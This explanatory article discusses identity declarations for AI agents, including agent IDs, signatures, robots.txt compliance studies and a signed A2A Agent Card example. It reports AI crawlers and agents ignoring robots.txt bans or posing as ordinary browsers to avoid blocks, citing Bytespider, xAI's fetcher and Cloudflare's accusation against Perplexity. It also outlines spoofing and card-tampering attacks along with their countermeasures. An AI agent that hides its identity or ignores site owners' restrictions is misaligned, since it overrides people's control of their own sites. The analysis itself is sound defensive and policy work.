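# Machine-readable identity declarations for AI agents

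## What an agent's identity declaration says and what it can prove

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by acting on other systems. Agents now browse websites, fill in forms, buy things and negotiate with other agents, often on sites whose owners have never dealt with the company behind the agent. An identity declaration is a statement, in a format software can read, of an agent's name, the organisation that runs it, its capabilities or its purpose. Browsers and crawlers have long named themselves in the User-Agent string, a free-text line in each web request. Newer standards require more structure or more proof. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an organisation publishes an Agent Card, a file that, according to *AI Identity* (2026), gives an agent's name, web address, skills and authentication requirements. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*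 (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft internet standard, Web Bot Auth, by which automated clients sign their web requests.

The organisation that runs an agent usually writes the declaration itself. If no third party has checked the content, it is a self-declaration. A self-declaration may be honest and useful, but to a website it can look exactly the same as a false one.

### A hotel receives a booking request

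Suppose a user wants a room in Porto for two nights in March, is willing to pay €300 in total, and gives the task to an agent. The company that owns the domain courier.example runs the agent and is therefore the operator. The agent sends a booking request to the hotel's own website, hotel.example, and the hotel is the recipient. (Both domains are fictitious.) One person can have two roles, since someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user. More parties can also be involved, since courier.example may have built its agent on another company's model, and the agent may pass part of the work to a second agent.

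Before it accepts the booking, the hotel would like to know whether the software is a booking agent or a script that copies room prices. It would also like to know which operator runs the software, so that it can call someone if the same request arrives thousands of times, and which user will stay in the room and owe the money if nobody turns up. Finally, it would like to know what the agent can do, such as complete a card payment or answer a question about arrival time, and what it is allowed to do. Capability and permission can easily differ. For example, the agent may be able to buy a non-refundable suite for €900 with the card details it holds, although the user agreed to €300.

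A dozen lines of text could answer all of these questions, but anyone can write them, including people with no connection to courier.example.

### The proposal for agent identifiers

The idea of giving agents this kind of identity is recent. In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* briefly suggested a unique identifier for each running agent, comparable to a business registration, with details of the user and other information about who is accountable. It also warned that bad actors would have strong reasons to spoof such a system by presenting false or borrowed identifiers.

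The first developed proposal came from Chan, Ezell and colleagues in *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024). They wanted governments, businesses and the public to be able to see where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they considered agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. They define an agent identifier as something that indicates whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and, if so, which one. Its designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only discloses that an agent is involved. For a request to an online service, the identifier could be as simple as a header, a labelled line sent with the request.

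Chan and colleagues attached an "agent card" to the identifier (the A2A Agent Card is a later, different document). Their card could include test results and past incidents for the underlying system, the particular agent's tools and permissions, and its goal, both as the user specified it and as the system appears to pursue it. It could also name the user, the developers, the supplier of the computing power and any people with whom the agent has interacted. A hotel that received such a card could check very little of it from its end of the connection. Chan and colleagues worried that a fuller card is more intrusive, so they thought the amount of detail should rise with the risk of the activity.

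Chan and colleagues foresaw varied uses for identifiers. A regulator could require agents to disclose to people that they are not human. Governments could use statistics on identifiers to learn how much agents operate in high-risk settings. A service could refuse a request that lacked certain guarantees, and a bank might admit only agents from deployers it trusts (their term for companies that run agents for users). After reports of a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to an agent card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. This last use works only if the identifier is genuine, and even then it might not make anyone answer for the harm. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. They also noted that an agent could avoid the scheme by skipping the interface made for software and clicking through a website as a person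 would.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) covers only the identifier and applies it to a smaller unit, the instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. It uses this smaller unit because two sessions of the same product can behave quite differently, either because users instruct them differently or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. An ID has two parts, an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any information about the instance, which the ID can either contain or link to. The hotel could then block the one session that has gone wrong and still accept every other booking from courier.example.

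*IDs for AI Systems* uses hotel booking as one example of why existing labels fall short. An access token for a booking service usually identifies a user or a device, and only for that service, so it is no use to a second hotel site. A string with the AI system's name is weaker still, since any attacker could copy it. In a scenario where an agent makes scam calls, Chan and colleagues concluded that IDs might save investigators time but not enable anything otherwise impossible. They recommended limited experiments, in which services might slow down instances without IDs but would still let them in.

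### Declaring, authenticating, authorising and attesting

Discussions of agent identity often use the word "verified" for four different acts. One is declaring, which means making a statement about oneself. The line "operator: courier.example" in the booking request is a declaration, whoever wrote it.

Authenticating a sender means checking that it is the party named in the declaration. People prove who they are with something they are, have or know, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password, and this is tied to a single body that nobody can clone. *AI Identity* argues that agents have nothing equivalent. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent within minutes and give them all the same secret. In practice, then, a hotel usually authenticates the holder of a secret, which may be the operator's whole fleet of agents.

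To authorise is to grant permission, and the booking involves two grants. The user authorises the agent to spend up to €300, and this grant of authority is called delegation. The hotel separately authorises the agent to use its booking system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, and delegation, which limits the authority passed to each agent. Records of both help the service decide, but it still has to enforce the limits.

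An attestation is a signed statement by a third party that something in a declaration is true, such as an auditor's statement that the agent deletes card details after payment. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, separates attestation from authorisation but uses the first to inform the second. The agent supplies its attestation evidence, the recipient checks it or sends it to a verification service, and the result becomes one input to the decision on access.

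Succeeding at one of these acts does little to establish the others. The hotel may authenticate courier.example beyond reasonable doubt and still not know whether the user agreed to a €900 suite. A prepaid voucher code can authorise a stay without identifying anyone.

The US standards agency NIST also treats these as distinct problems. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, sought public comment separately on identification, authentication and authorisation, with delegation under authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But NIST's planned first project covers agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources,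 such as a booking agent unfamiliar to hotel.example, for possible later work.

### Signatures, TLS and well-known addresses

Most of the proof available to the hotel relies on public-key cryptography. The operator generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, a short string sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. The test fails if somebody changes even one digit of the room price on the way, and in practice nobody can produce a signature that passes without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that person or organization is or whether the message is true.

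Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, uses such keys to encrypt a connection and to show visitors that they have reached the right site. The site presents a certificate, a statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust. Usually only the website presents a certificate, so the agent can confirm that it has reached the real hotel.example, but the hotel learns nothing about the agent. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, though *AI Identity* rates this as insufficient on its own for authenticating agents.

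The hotel also needs to know where to find the operator's public key. By convention, websites keep certain files at fixed addresses under the path `/.well-known/`. If courier.example publishes its public keys in an agreed file there, called a key directory, the hotel's software can fetch them over TLS without any earlier contact between the two companies. Outsiders cannot normally place files on courier.example's website, so if a signature matches a key in that directory, the signer either received the private key from courier.example or stole it.

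*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) describes three attacks that these tools have to withstand. In tampering, an attacker alters the ID in transit, which TLS protects against. In ID spoofing, the attacker invents an ID and attributes it to courier.example. The hotel can detect the forgery by checking the digital signature, provided it has the right public key. Instance spoofing is harder to handle. The attacker copies courier.example's genuine, signed ID and attaches it to a different agent, and the signature is still valid because the ID is unchanged. The remedy is to bind the ID to the particular output or request. The paper cites C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media come from, as a model for this. Signing a static declaration on a website does not by itself create such a binding.

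### How far the hotel can get

The hotel can establish progressively more about the operator, starting with a bare claim and moving through control of a key, control of a domain, a named legal entity, and good conduct. Each level needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. The hotel also needs separate evidence of the user's permission, whatever it has established about the operator.

An unsigned claim gives the hotel only the text "operator: courier.example". A signature also lets the hotel link requests over time. If the signatures on this week's request and last week's both verify with the same public key, both requests came from the same key-holder, or from people who share the key. The hotel can then start a record for that key, such as eleven bookings and no unpaid bills. It still doesn't know the key-holder's name, and a fraudster with a bad record can generate a new key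 in less than a second and start again.

To link a key to a domain, the hotel needs the domain to publish or otherwise confirm the key. Web Bot Auth works at this level. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth identities as "rooted in the DNS", the internet's system of domain names. The hotel then has a public name that it can look up, contact or block, but the name doesn't prove which company is behind it. Whoever registers courier-bookings.example can publish a key there and pass every test under that name, and a busy hotel may well mistake the domain for that of the firm it knows.

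Certificate authorities already have a procedure for linking a website to a legal entity. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, in force since August 2026, set the rules for Extended Validation certificates, which name the organisation that controls a site. Besides control of the domain, the authority must verify that the organisation legally exists, is in operation, and has a physical address and a reliable means of contact, and that the people who requested and approved the certificate had the authority to do so. A signature or a key directory proves none of this. Because the certificates are for websites, the hotel can use the rules as a guide to the evidence a legal name requires, but not as a ready-made check on an agent.

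*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the corresponding process for agents identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when, for example, a court case requires it.

Proof of who runs an agent does not show that the agent behaves well. Extended Validation certificates focus on identity "and not on the behavior of the Subject", and the CA/Browser Forum expressly disclaims any assurance that the named organisation obeys the law, is honest or is safe to do business with. Courier.example may belong to a properly registered company whose agent books the wrong dates. To judge the agent's reliability, the hotel would need test results, incident records or its own experience, and even an honest author can get such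 information wrong. For this reason, Chan and colleagues distinguish verifiability from accuracy in *IDs for AI Systems*. They note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the document describing the system.

The hotel could rely on a third party's attestation of good conduct, but then it has to judge the third party. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy practices of websites and often skipped checks it claimed to make. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman, who found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. They treat this as adverse selection, in which a certificate that is easy to get appeals most to the sites that have the most trouble winning trust in other ways.

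## What robots.txt and older bot labels achieved

Websites had automated visitors long before AI agents existed. Most were crawlers, programs that download pages by following links, usually for a search engine. Since the 1990s, crawlers have sent their names with their requests, and site owners have used those names to specify what each crawler may fetch. This is the web's longest experience with self-declaration, and researchers have measured parts of it.

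### A name that anyone can type

A crawler gives its name in the User-Agent string. According to OpenAI's documentation, its training crawler sends a string that starts much like a browser's and then adds "GPTBot/1.3" and a link to a page about the crawler. Nothing checks this text in transit, so a scraper can send Googlebot's string to a site that favours Google, or an ordinary Chrome browser's string to avoid looking like a crawler.

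Some companies also use the name to declare a purpose. OpenAI collects training data as GPTBot, runs its search service with OAI-SearchBot, and fetches a page as ChatGPT-User when someone asks ChatGPT a question. A site can refuse the first and admit the others, provided the company uses the names as documented. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that Meta's assistant visited their test site under two names that Meta also used to collect training data, instead of its documented name, Meta-ExternalFetcher. A rule for the documented name would have had no effect on those visits.

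### Checking a visitor that claims to be Googlebot

An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, is much harder to fake than a name. The server sends its reply to that address, so a client that fakes its address never receives the page. If an operator publishes the addresses its crawler uses, a site can check its log against them. Google began publishing such lists for Googlebot, its search crawler, in November 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* (2021). Until then, Google had relied on the DNS, telling site owners to look up the visitor's name there (Google, 2006).

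Suppose the log of hotel.example shows a request from 66.249.66.1, an address taken from Google's own instructions, with Googlebot's name in the User-Agent string. The hotel's administrator first runs a reverse lookup, which finds the name attached to an address, and gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. The ending is right, since Google's crawlers and fetchers use names under googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com. The administrator then runs a forward lookup, which finds the address attached to that name. It matches the address in the log, so the visitor passes the check.

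A reverse lookup alone proves almost nothing, because whoever controls an IP address also controls the name that the lookup returns. A scraper at 203.0.113.9 can give its address the name crawl-1.googlebot.com, and Google warned site owners about this in 2006. But only Google can edit the records of googlebot.com, so the scraper can't control the forward lookup. When the administrator looks up the name, the result will be a different address or none, and the visitor fails the check.

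A pass shows only that the request came from one of Google's addresses. Google uses names under googleusercontent.com for some fetches that users trigger, and gives the example of a site hosted on Google Cloud that downloads news feeds for its users. Such a request comes from Google's network but isn't from Googlebot, so the administrator has to check the whole name, not only its ending.

Address lists also go out of date when an operator adds or gives up addresses, and many operators never publish one. Liu and colleagues found published addresses for only nine of 21 AI crawlers. An agent that runs on a user's computer shares an IP address with the rest of the household, so no operator could list that address in advance.

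Neither method helps with a bot that doesn't identify itself. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that the search tool of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sends the user-agent strings of Safari and Chrome on a Mac and spreads its requests over more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting providers. A double lookup can expose a false Googlebot, but a Chrome string doesn't name an operator to check. Signed requests would let an operator prove its identity from any network, but they too work only if the operator chooses to use them.

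### A file of requests

In 1994 Martijn Koster, a webmaster whose site automated clients were overwhelming, came up with a simple remedy. A site would publish a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address, and crawlers would read it before they fetched anything else. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal convention for more than twenty years. The file at hotel.example might look like this:

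```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
```

A crawler follows the group of rules that names it or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk. Under the hotel's robots.txt file, Googlebot may fetch everything, GPTBot nothing, and all other crawlers everything except the booking pages. The crawler does this matching itself. The hotel's server sends the file and then answers the next request, whether or not the rules allow it.

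A rule for GPTBot therefore depends on OpenAI's honesty. The crawler has to follow the robots.txt rules listed under its name and send that name with every request. Without the name, the website's owner can't tell from the log who broke the rule.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, turned the robots.txt convention into a proposed standard in 2022 without adding any enforcement. *RFC 9309* says that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules, and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A hotel that writes "Allow" under Googlebot's name does not verify that a crawler using that name is Googlebot. To keep a crawler out, the hotel needs a password, a block on the server or some other barrier.

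A site owner also has to know a crawler's name to write a rule for it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, notes that the only way to stop an unknown bot is to disallow all bots. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample had only rules for all crawlers. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, collected 582,281 files from popular domains and found that about 7% named at least one crawler connected with a large language model.

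Owners of sites with no rule against AI crawlers may still object to them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they knew what it was, 75% wanted to disallow AI crawlers. The website builder Squarespace lets owners do this with a single button, yet only 17% of 293 artists' sites there had the option switched on. A rule may also reflect somebody else's decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes owners who write their own file from those who copy one, switch on a setting or simply choose a platform.

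Rules that name a crawler work poorly when the same crawler collects pages for two purposes, such as search and AI training. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, more than a third of classified crawler requests come from such mixed-use bots, so a site that blocks a crawler to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results. To avoid this, Google and Apple tell site owners to write rules for Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended, names that no crawler uses, and promise to keep those sites' pages out of AI training. The ordinary crawlers still visit, and the owner has to trust the company's promise because the site's logs would look the same if the company broke it.

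### What the compliance studies found

Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled experiment. They put four robots.txt files on one busy site at their institution, one after another, for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions and served as a baseline. The second specified a 30-second wait between page requests, using a common directive that isn't part of the official standard. The third limited most crawlers to pages under a single path, and the fourth banned most of them from the whole site. They calculated what share of each crawler's requests complied. Under the total ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant.

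| Type of client | 30-second wait | One path only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers (browsers that software runs without a window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average for each rule, all types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, concludes from this experiment that crawlers obey stricter rules less often. The averages support that, but the results for individual types of crawler are erratic. AI assistants respected a total ban perfectly but mostly ignored a partial one, which is hard to explain. Because the averages count every request, a few busy crawlers can shift the result for a whole type. Some crawlers that scored well on the 30-second wait had been just as slow before the rule existed. During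 the total ban, 15 of 47 crawlers never requested robots.txt.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the big search engines, because the institution had asked for eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, to be exempt from the two stricter files. Kim and colleagues identified crawlers by their User-Agent strings, so they did not count a crawler as a known bot if it used a normal browser's string. If a bot copied a known crawler's string, its violations would have been attributed to that crawler.

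Liu and colleagues tested compliance with robots.txt on two small websites of their own. One banned all crawlers and the other banned AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited without an invitation. Seven complied, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read robots.txt but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

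Liu and colleagues also asked AI assistants to open the sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in assistants read robots.txt and stayed out. For apps by other developers that users could open inside ChatGPT, the researchers started from a list of the top 5,000 and traced the ones that could fetch web pages to 23 separate crawlers. One of these obeyed robots.txt, one requested the file incorrectly because of a bug, one usually didn't request it, and the other 20 never did. In this study, large companies were more likely to comply than small developers.

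Even the large companies were inconsistent. Cui and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User read pages on websites that had banned it, and they confirmed this on their own server. Their finding conflicts with the test by Liu and colleagues, perhaps because OpenAI's practice changed or varied between requests. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT-User honoured robots.txt. It later dropped that promise, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported, and now says in its documentation that for ChatGPT-User "robots.txt rules may not apply".

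In the newest measurement, made between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two sites they controlled. They put a tag for the service in each page's address, so they could trace a request to the right company even if its User-Agent string was false. Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested it, and the researchers saw no robots.txt request that they could attribute to xAI.

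Because both sites allowed every crawler, this study shows which fetchers read the rules but not which would break a ban, although a fetcher can't obey a ban that its operator has never read. Chen and colleagues also tested a second voluntary convention, Retry-After, a message that a busy server sends to request a delay. When they requested ten seconds, no service waited that long and then tried again.

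Companies that sell access controls or licences also publish figures. Slashdot's *Multiple AI Companies Ignore Robots.Txt Files, Scrape Web Content, Says Licensing Firm* reports a warning that TollBit sent to publishers. TollBit brokers licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, so it benefits when publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't protect them. It also didn't name the 50 websites it was working with. The warning agrees with the academic tests, so it may well be right, but it adds little to them.

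### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

On August 4th, 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using "stealthy, undeclared crawlers" to get around bans (Contrary Research, 2025). Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, so it sees a great deal of crawler activity. It said that after sites disallowed Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity fetched their pages anyway, using other User-Agent strings and changing networks. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic.

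According to a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, Perplexity responded that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser for AI agents that makes three to six million of the requests daily and that Perplexity said it used only occasionally. Perplexity also said that its agents fetch a page only when a user asks for something that requires it, and only as much as the request requires. On this view, fetching for a user is not crawling, and robots.txt does not apply to it.

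The second answer has some merit. People's browsers don't consult robots.txt, and RFC 9309's example of a crawler is a search engine program that repeatedly follows links to build an index. Liu and colleagues think the standard doesn't clearly cover user-triggered visits. Other companies side with Perplexity on this point. Google states that its user-triggered fetchers ignore the file, and OpenAI reserves the right to do so. Anthropic's policy is that all its bots respect it.

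But an AI service doesn't always fetch a page for just one person. Chen and colleagues had one customer ask about a page, then had another ask a different question about it. In every completed trial through their programming interfaces, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second customer from a stored copy, without a new request to the site. This is closer to how a search engine uses its index than to how a browser fetches pages for its user. The test did not cover Perplexity's programming interface, so the result counts against the general argument more than against Perplexity.

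More importantly for identity declarations, the second answer would excuse only the fetching. A company can ignore robots.txt under its own name, as Google does, and a site that objects can then block that name or the company's addresses. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity also hid its name, and fetching pages for users doesn't explain why it would need to.

It is harder to tell whether Cloudflare was right. Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since a month earlier it had started letting websites charge AI companies for crawling, and Perplexity has an interest in denying the accusation. Because the requests did not identify their sender, Cloudflare had to infer who was behind them. That inference is weaker when an agent company rents browsers from another firm.

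### Why search engines complied, and whether agents will

Large search engines have mostly kept to robots.txt, and Google still states that its common crawlers always respect it on automatic crawls. Nobody has tested the reasons directly, but the usual explanation is that search engines sent visitors to the sites they copied, so most sites wanted to be crawled and a search engine lost little by obeying the few that did not. Only a handful of search engines mattered, and site owners knew their crawlers by name, so owners would have noticed if one ignored a ban and known whom to blame.

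AI services that answer questions have weakened the exchange. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked on a link inside an AI summary only about 1% of the time. Publishers responded by banning AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restricted these crawlers from almost none of the text from the most actively maintained domains in several large training collections in April 2023, and from more than a quarter of it a year later. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 71 domains that had shut out every robot, presumably including some harmless ones. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, note that AI can lower demand for news sites but can also send them readers.

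If courier.example's agent books a room, the hotel gets a paying guest, which is worth more than a visit to its home page. The exchange therefore works fairly well for agents that spend money and poorly for agents that read articles and take the content away. Many agents do both, and may read twenty hotel sites to make one booking.

An agent also loses more by obeying a ban than a search engine does. Hardly any users notice when a search engine leaves out one site, but a user who tells an agent to open a particular page notices at once if it refuses, and may switch to an agent that ignores the ban. This situation arises more often than it used to. On Cloudflare's network, fetches triggered by users' questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

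Reputation still matters to large companies, so Cloudflare could punish Perplexity by taking it off a list. The developers behind the 20 crawlers that never read robots.txt had no such reputation to lose, and few site owners would have recognised their names. Cui and colleagues found 15,646 different bot names in their collection of robots.txt files, far more than any site owner could keep track of. Anyone with a home computer can now run an agent, so the condition that only a few firms mattered mostly no longer holds.

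Any system that acts on declared names also gives operators a reason not to declare one, because the penalties fall on those who do. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that 9% of European websites and 26% of North American ones disallow Claude-User. Anthropic can't fetch those pages because its fetcher gives its name and obeys the rule. Site owners can't write an equivalent rule for xAI's fetcher, which sends a browser's name.

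Liu and colleagues measured something similar for blocks that servers enforce. They visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an automated browser that sent an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, then visited again using the names of two Anthropic crawlers and changed nothing else. About 14% of the sites admitted the browser when it identified as Chrome but blocked it when it identified as the crawlers. An operator who only wants the page therefore has an incentive to identify its crawler as an ordinary browser.

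### Where the file has legal weight

*Putting GenAI on Notice* concludes that following robots.txt is voluntary and that ignoring it is not clearly illegal. Since that paper appeared in April 2025, the European Union has given the file more weight, at least for training data. EU copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has reserved that use, which for online works can be done with a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. Under the code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, companies that sign the copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as defined in RFC 9309.

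Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The commitment concerns crawling for AI training, so it doesn't clearly apply to an agent that opens a hotel's page to make a booking.

US courts have so far given the file less weight. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, claiming that by ignoring its robots.txt files OpenAI had violated the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that robots.txt controls access to a website no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. The ruling did not decide the separate claim that OpenAI infringed Ziff Davis's copyright by copying its articles. US courts also have not settled whether an agent must identify itself. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary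 injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose shopping agent did not identify itself in the User-Agent string.

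## Writing and publishing an agent's description

The User-Agent string has room for a name and perhaps a link. An operator that wants to say more about its agent can publish a structured description at a web address for other software to fetch. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol's Agent Card is the format to start with, because it has a stable specification and most others are still drafts.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The first stable specification, version 1.0, came out in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Anyone who writes a card needs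 to know the version, because 1.0 renamed and moved fields. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything about these fields in guides from 2025, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong. Software vendors also needed time to catch up. MuleSoft moved its connector from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 only in August, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

### An Agent Card for courier.example

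An Agent Card describes an agent that accepts tasks from other software. Suppose a travel planner, trips.example (also fictitious), has an agent that plans whole holidays and wants another agent to book the hotel. It fetches `https://courier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json` and receives this file:

```
{
  "name": "Courier Booking Agent",
  "description": "Books hotel rooms within a price limit.",
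  "version": "1.4.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Courier Travel Ltd",
    "url": "https://courier.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://courier.example/a2a/v1",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "courierLogin": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
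        "openIdConnectUrl": "https://courier.example/.well-known/openid-configuration"
      }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json", "text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-room",
    "name": "Book a hotel room",
    "description": "Books one room for given dates, up to a maximum total price. Returns the hotel's booking reference and the price.",
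    "tags": ["hotel", "booking"],
    "examples": ["Book a double room in Porto, 14 to 16 March, for at most 300 euros in total."]
  }]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every top-level field shown here except `provider` and `securitySchemes`. The `name` and `description` are free text for people and other agents. The `version` is Courier's own version number for its agent, not the A2A version.

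The `supportedInterfaces` list gives the addresses that accept tasks. Each entry has a web address, the version of A2A used there, and a `protocolBinding`, which is the form requests must take. The three official forms are JSON-RPC, gRPC and HTTP+JSON. An operator lists its preferred interface first, and the client (the software that sends the task) uses the first one it supports. Courier could add a second entry marked 0.3 for clients that haven't upgraded, if its server still handles that version.

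The name `capabilities` is misleading, since the field covers only optional features of the protocol. `streaming` lets an agent send updates over an open connection while it works, and `pushNotifications` lets it send them later to an address the client has supplied, which is useful if a hotel takes an hour to confirm. The `skills` field describes what the agent can do for a customer. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and the example request is optional. The specification defines skills loosely, as things the agent "is likely to succeed at".

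The input and output modes are standard labels for types of content. Courier's agent accepts a plain sentence or structured data and always replies with structured data. The `securitySchemes` entry describes how trips.example can log in, here through OpenID Connect, but contains no password or key. Another optional field, `securityRequirements`, lists the schemes a client must use. The specification's sample card calls this field `security`, but authors should use the name in the specification's table of fields.

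The optional `provider` entry names the organisation behind the agent, so a card can meet the specification without naming anyone who runs the agent. There is also no standard field for a contact address, a company registration number, the underlying AI model, a spending limit or a record of past incidents. Chan and colleagues wanted several of these on the agent card they proposed in 2024. An operator can add any of the missing details through an extension, but other software won't necessarily read it.

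### Putting the card online

Courier puts the file on its web server at the fixed address and serves it over TLS. The card has to be readable without a login, even though the agent itself should require one. Ghumare describes a common mistake where developers put the same login check in front of both, which stops new clients from finding out how to log in. Clients can also get cards from registries, which list many agents, or have a card's address in their settings.

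Clients often reuse a saved copy of a card instead of fetching it for every task. The specification therefore recommends that the server state how long a copy stays fresh and attach an ETag, a short label for the current edition of the file. When the copy expires, the client sends back its label, and the server sends a new card only if the label has changed. The operator can derive the label from the card's `version` number or from a hash, a short string computed from the whole file. The hash is safer because if Courier removed a skill without raising the version number, a label based on that number would stay the same and clients would keep the old card.

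### Signing the card

Courier can sign the card, though the specification doesn't require it. A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, and JSON allows many ways to write the same content. These two lines mean the same thing, but a signature made for one would fail on the other:

```
{"name": "Courier Booking Agent", "version": "1.4.0"}
{"version":"1.4.0","name":"Courier Booking Agent"}
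```

Courier's software therefore begins by putting the card into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. It leaves out the `signatures` field, since a signature can't cover itself. It also drops fields that merely hold a default value, such as an empty list of extensions, but keeps required fields and optional settings that the author made explicitly, such as `"streaming": false`. Then it applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an existing internet standard, which sorts the field names, removes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers and text in a uniform way. Courier's card now begins:

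```
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":true,"streaming":false},"defaultInputModes":["application/json","text/plain"],
```

The signature follows a second standard, JSON Web Signature. Courier's software writes a short header that gives the signing algorithm (`alg`), the name of the key (`kid`) and, optionally, the web address of the matching public key (`jku`):

```
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"key-1","jku":"https://courier.example/agent-keys.json"}
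```

It encodes the header and the canonical card as two strings of web-safe characters, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with Courier's private key. It then adds the encoded header and the signature to the card under `signatures`. A card can have several signatures, so Courier can introduce a new key before retiring the old one.

To check the card, trips.example fetches the public key named in the signature's header, or uses a copy that it already trusts. It then puts the received card into canonical form, again without the `signatures` field, and verifies the signature against it. Suppose someone copies Courier's card and changes only the address under `supportedInterfaces`, so that bookings go to another server. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this "shadowing". The check fails because the altered card no longer matches Courier's signature.

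The attacker can still sign the altered card with a new key and change `jku` to the address of that key. The signature is then valid, so trips.example must also check that the key is Courier's, for instance by accepting only key files on courier.example or keeping its own list of trusted keys. The specification allows such a list but doesn't require one. It recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

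Ghumare's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website explains that a signature protects the integrity of the card, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation both claim too much when they advertise signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification".

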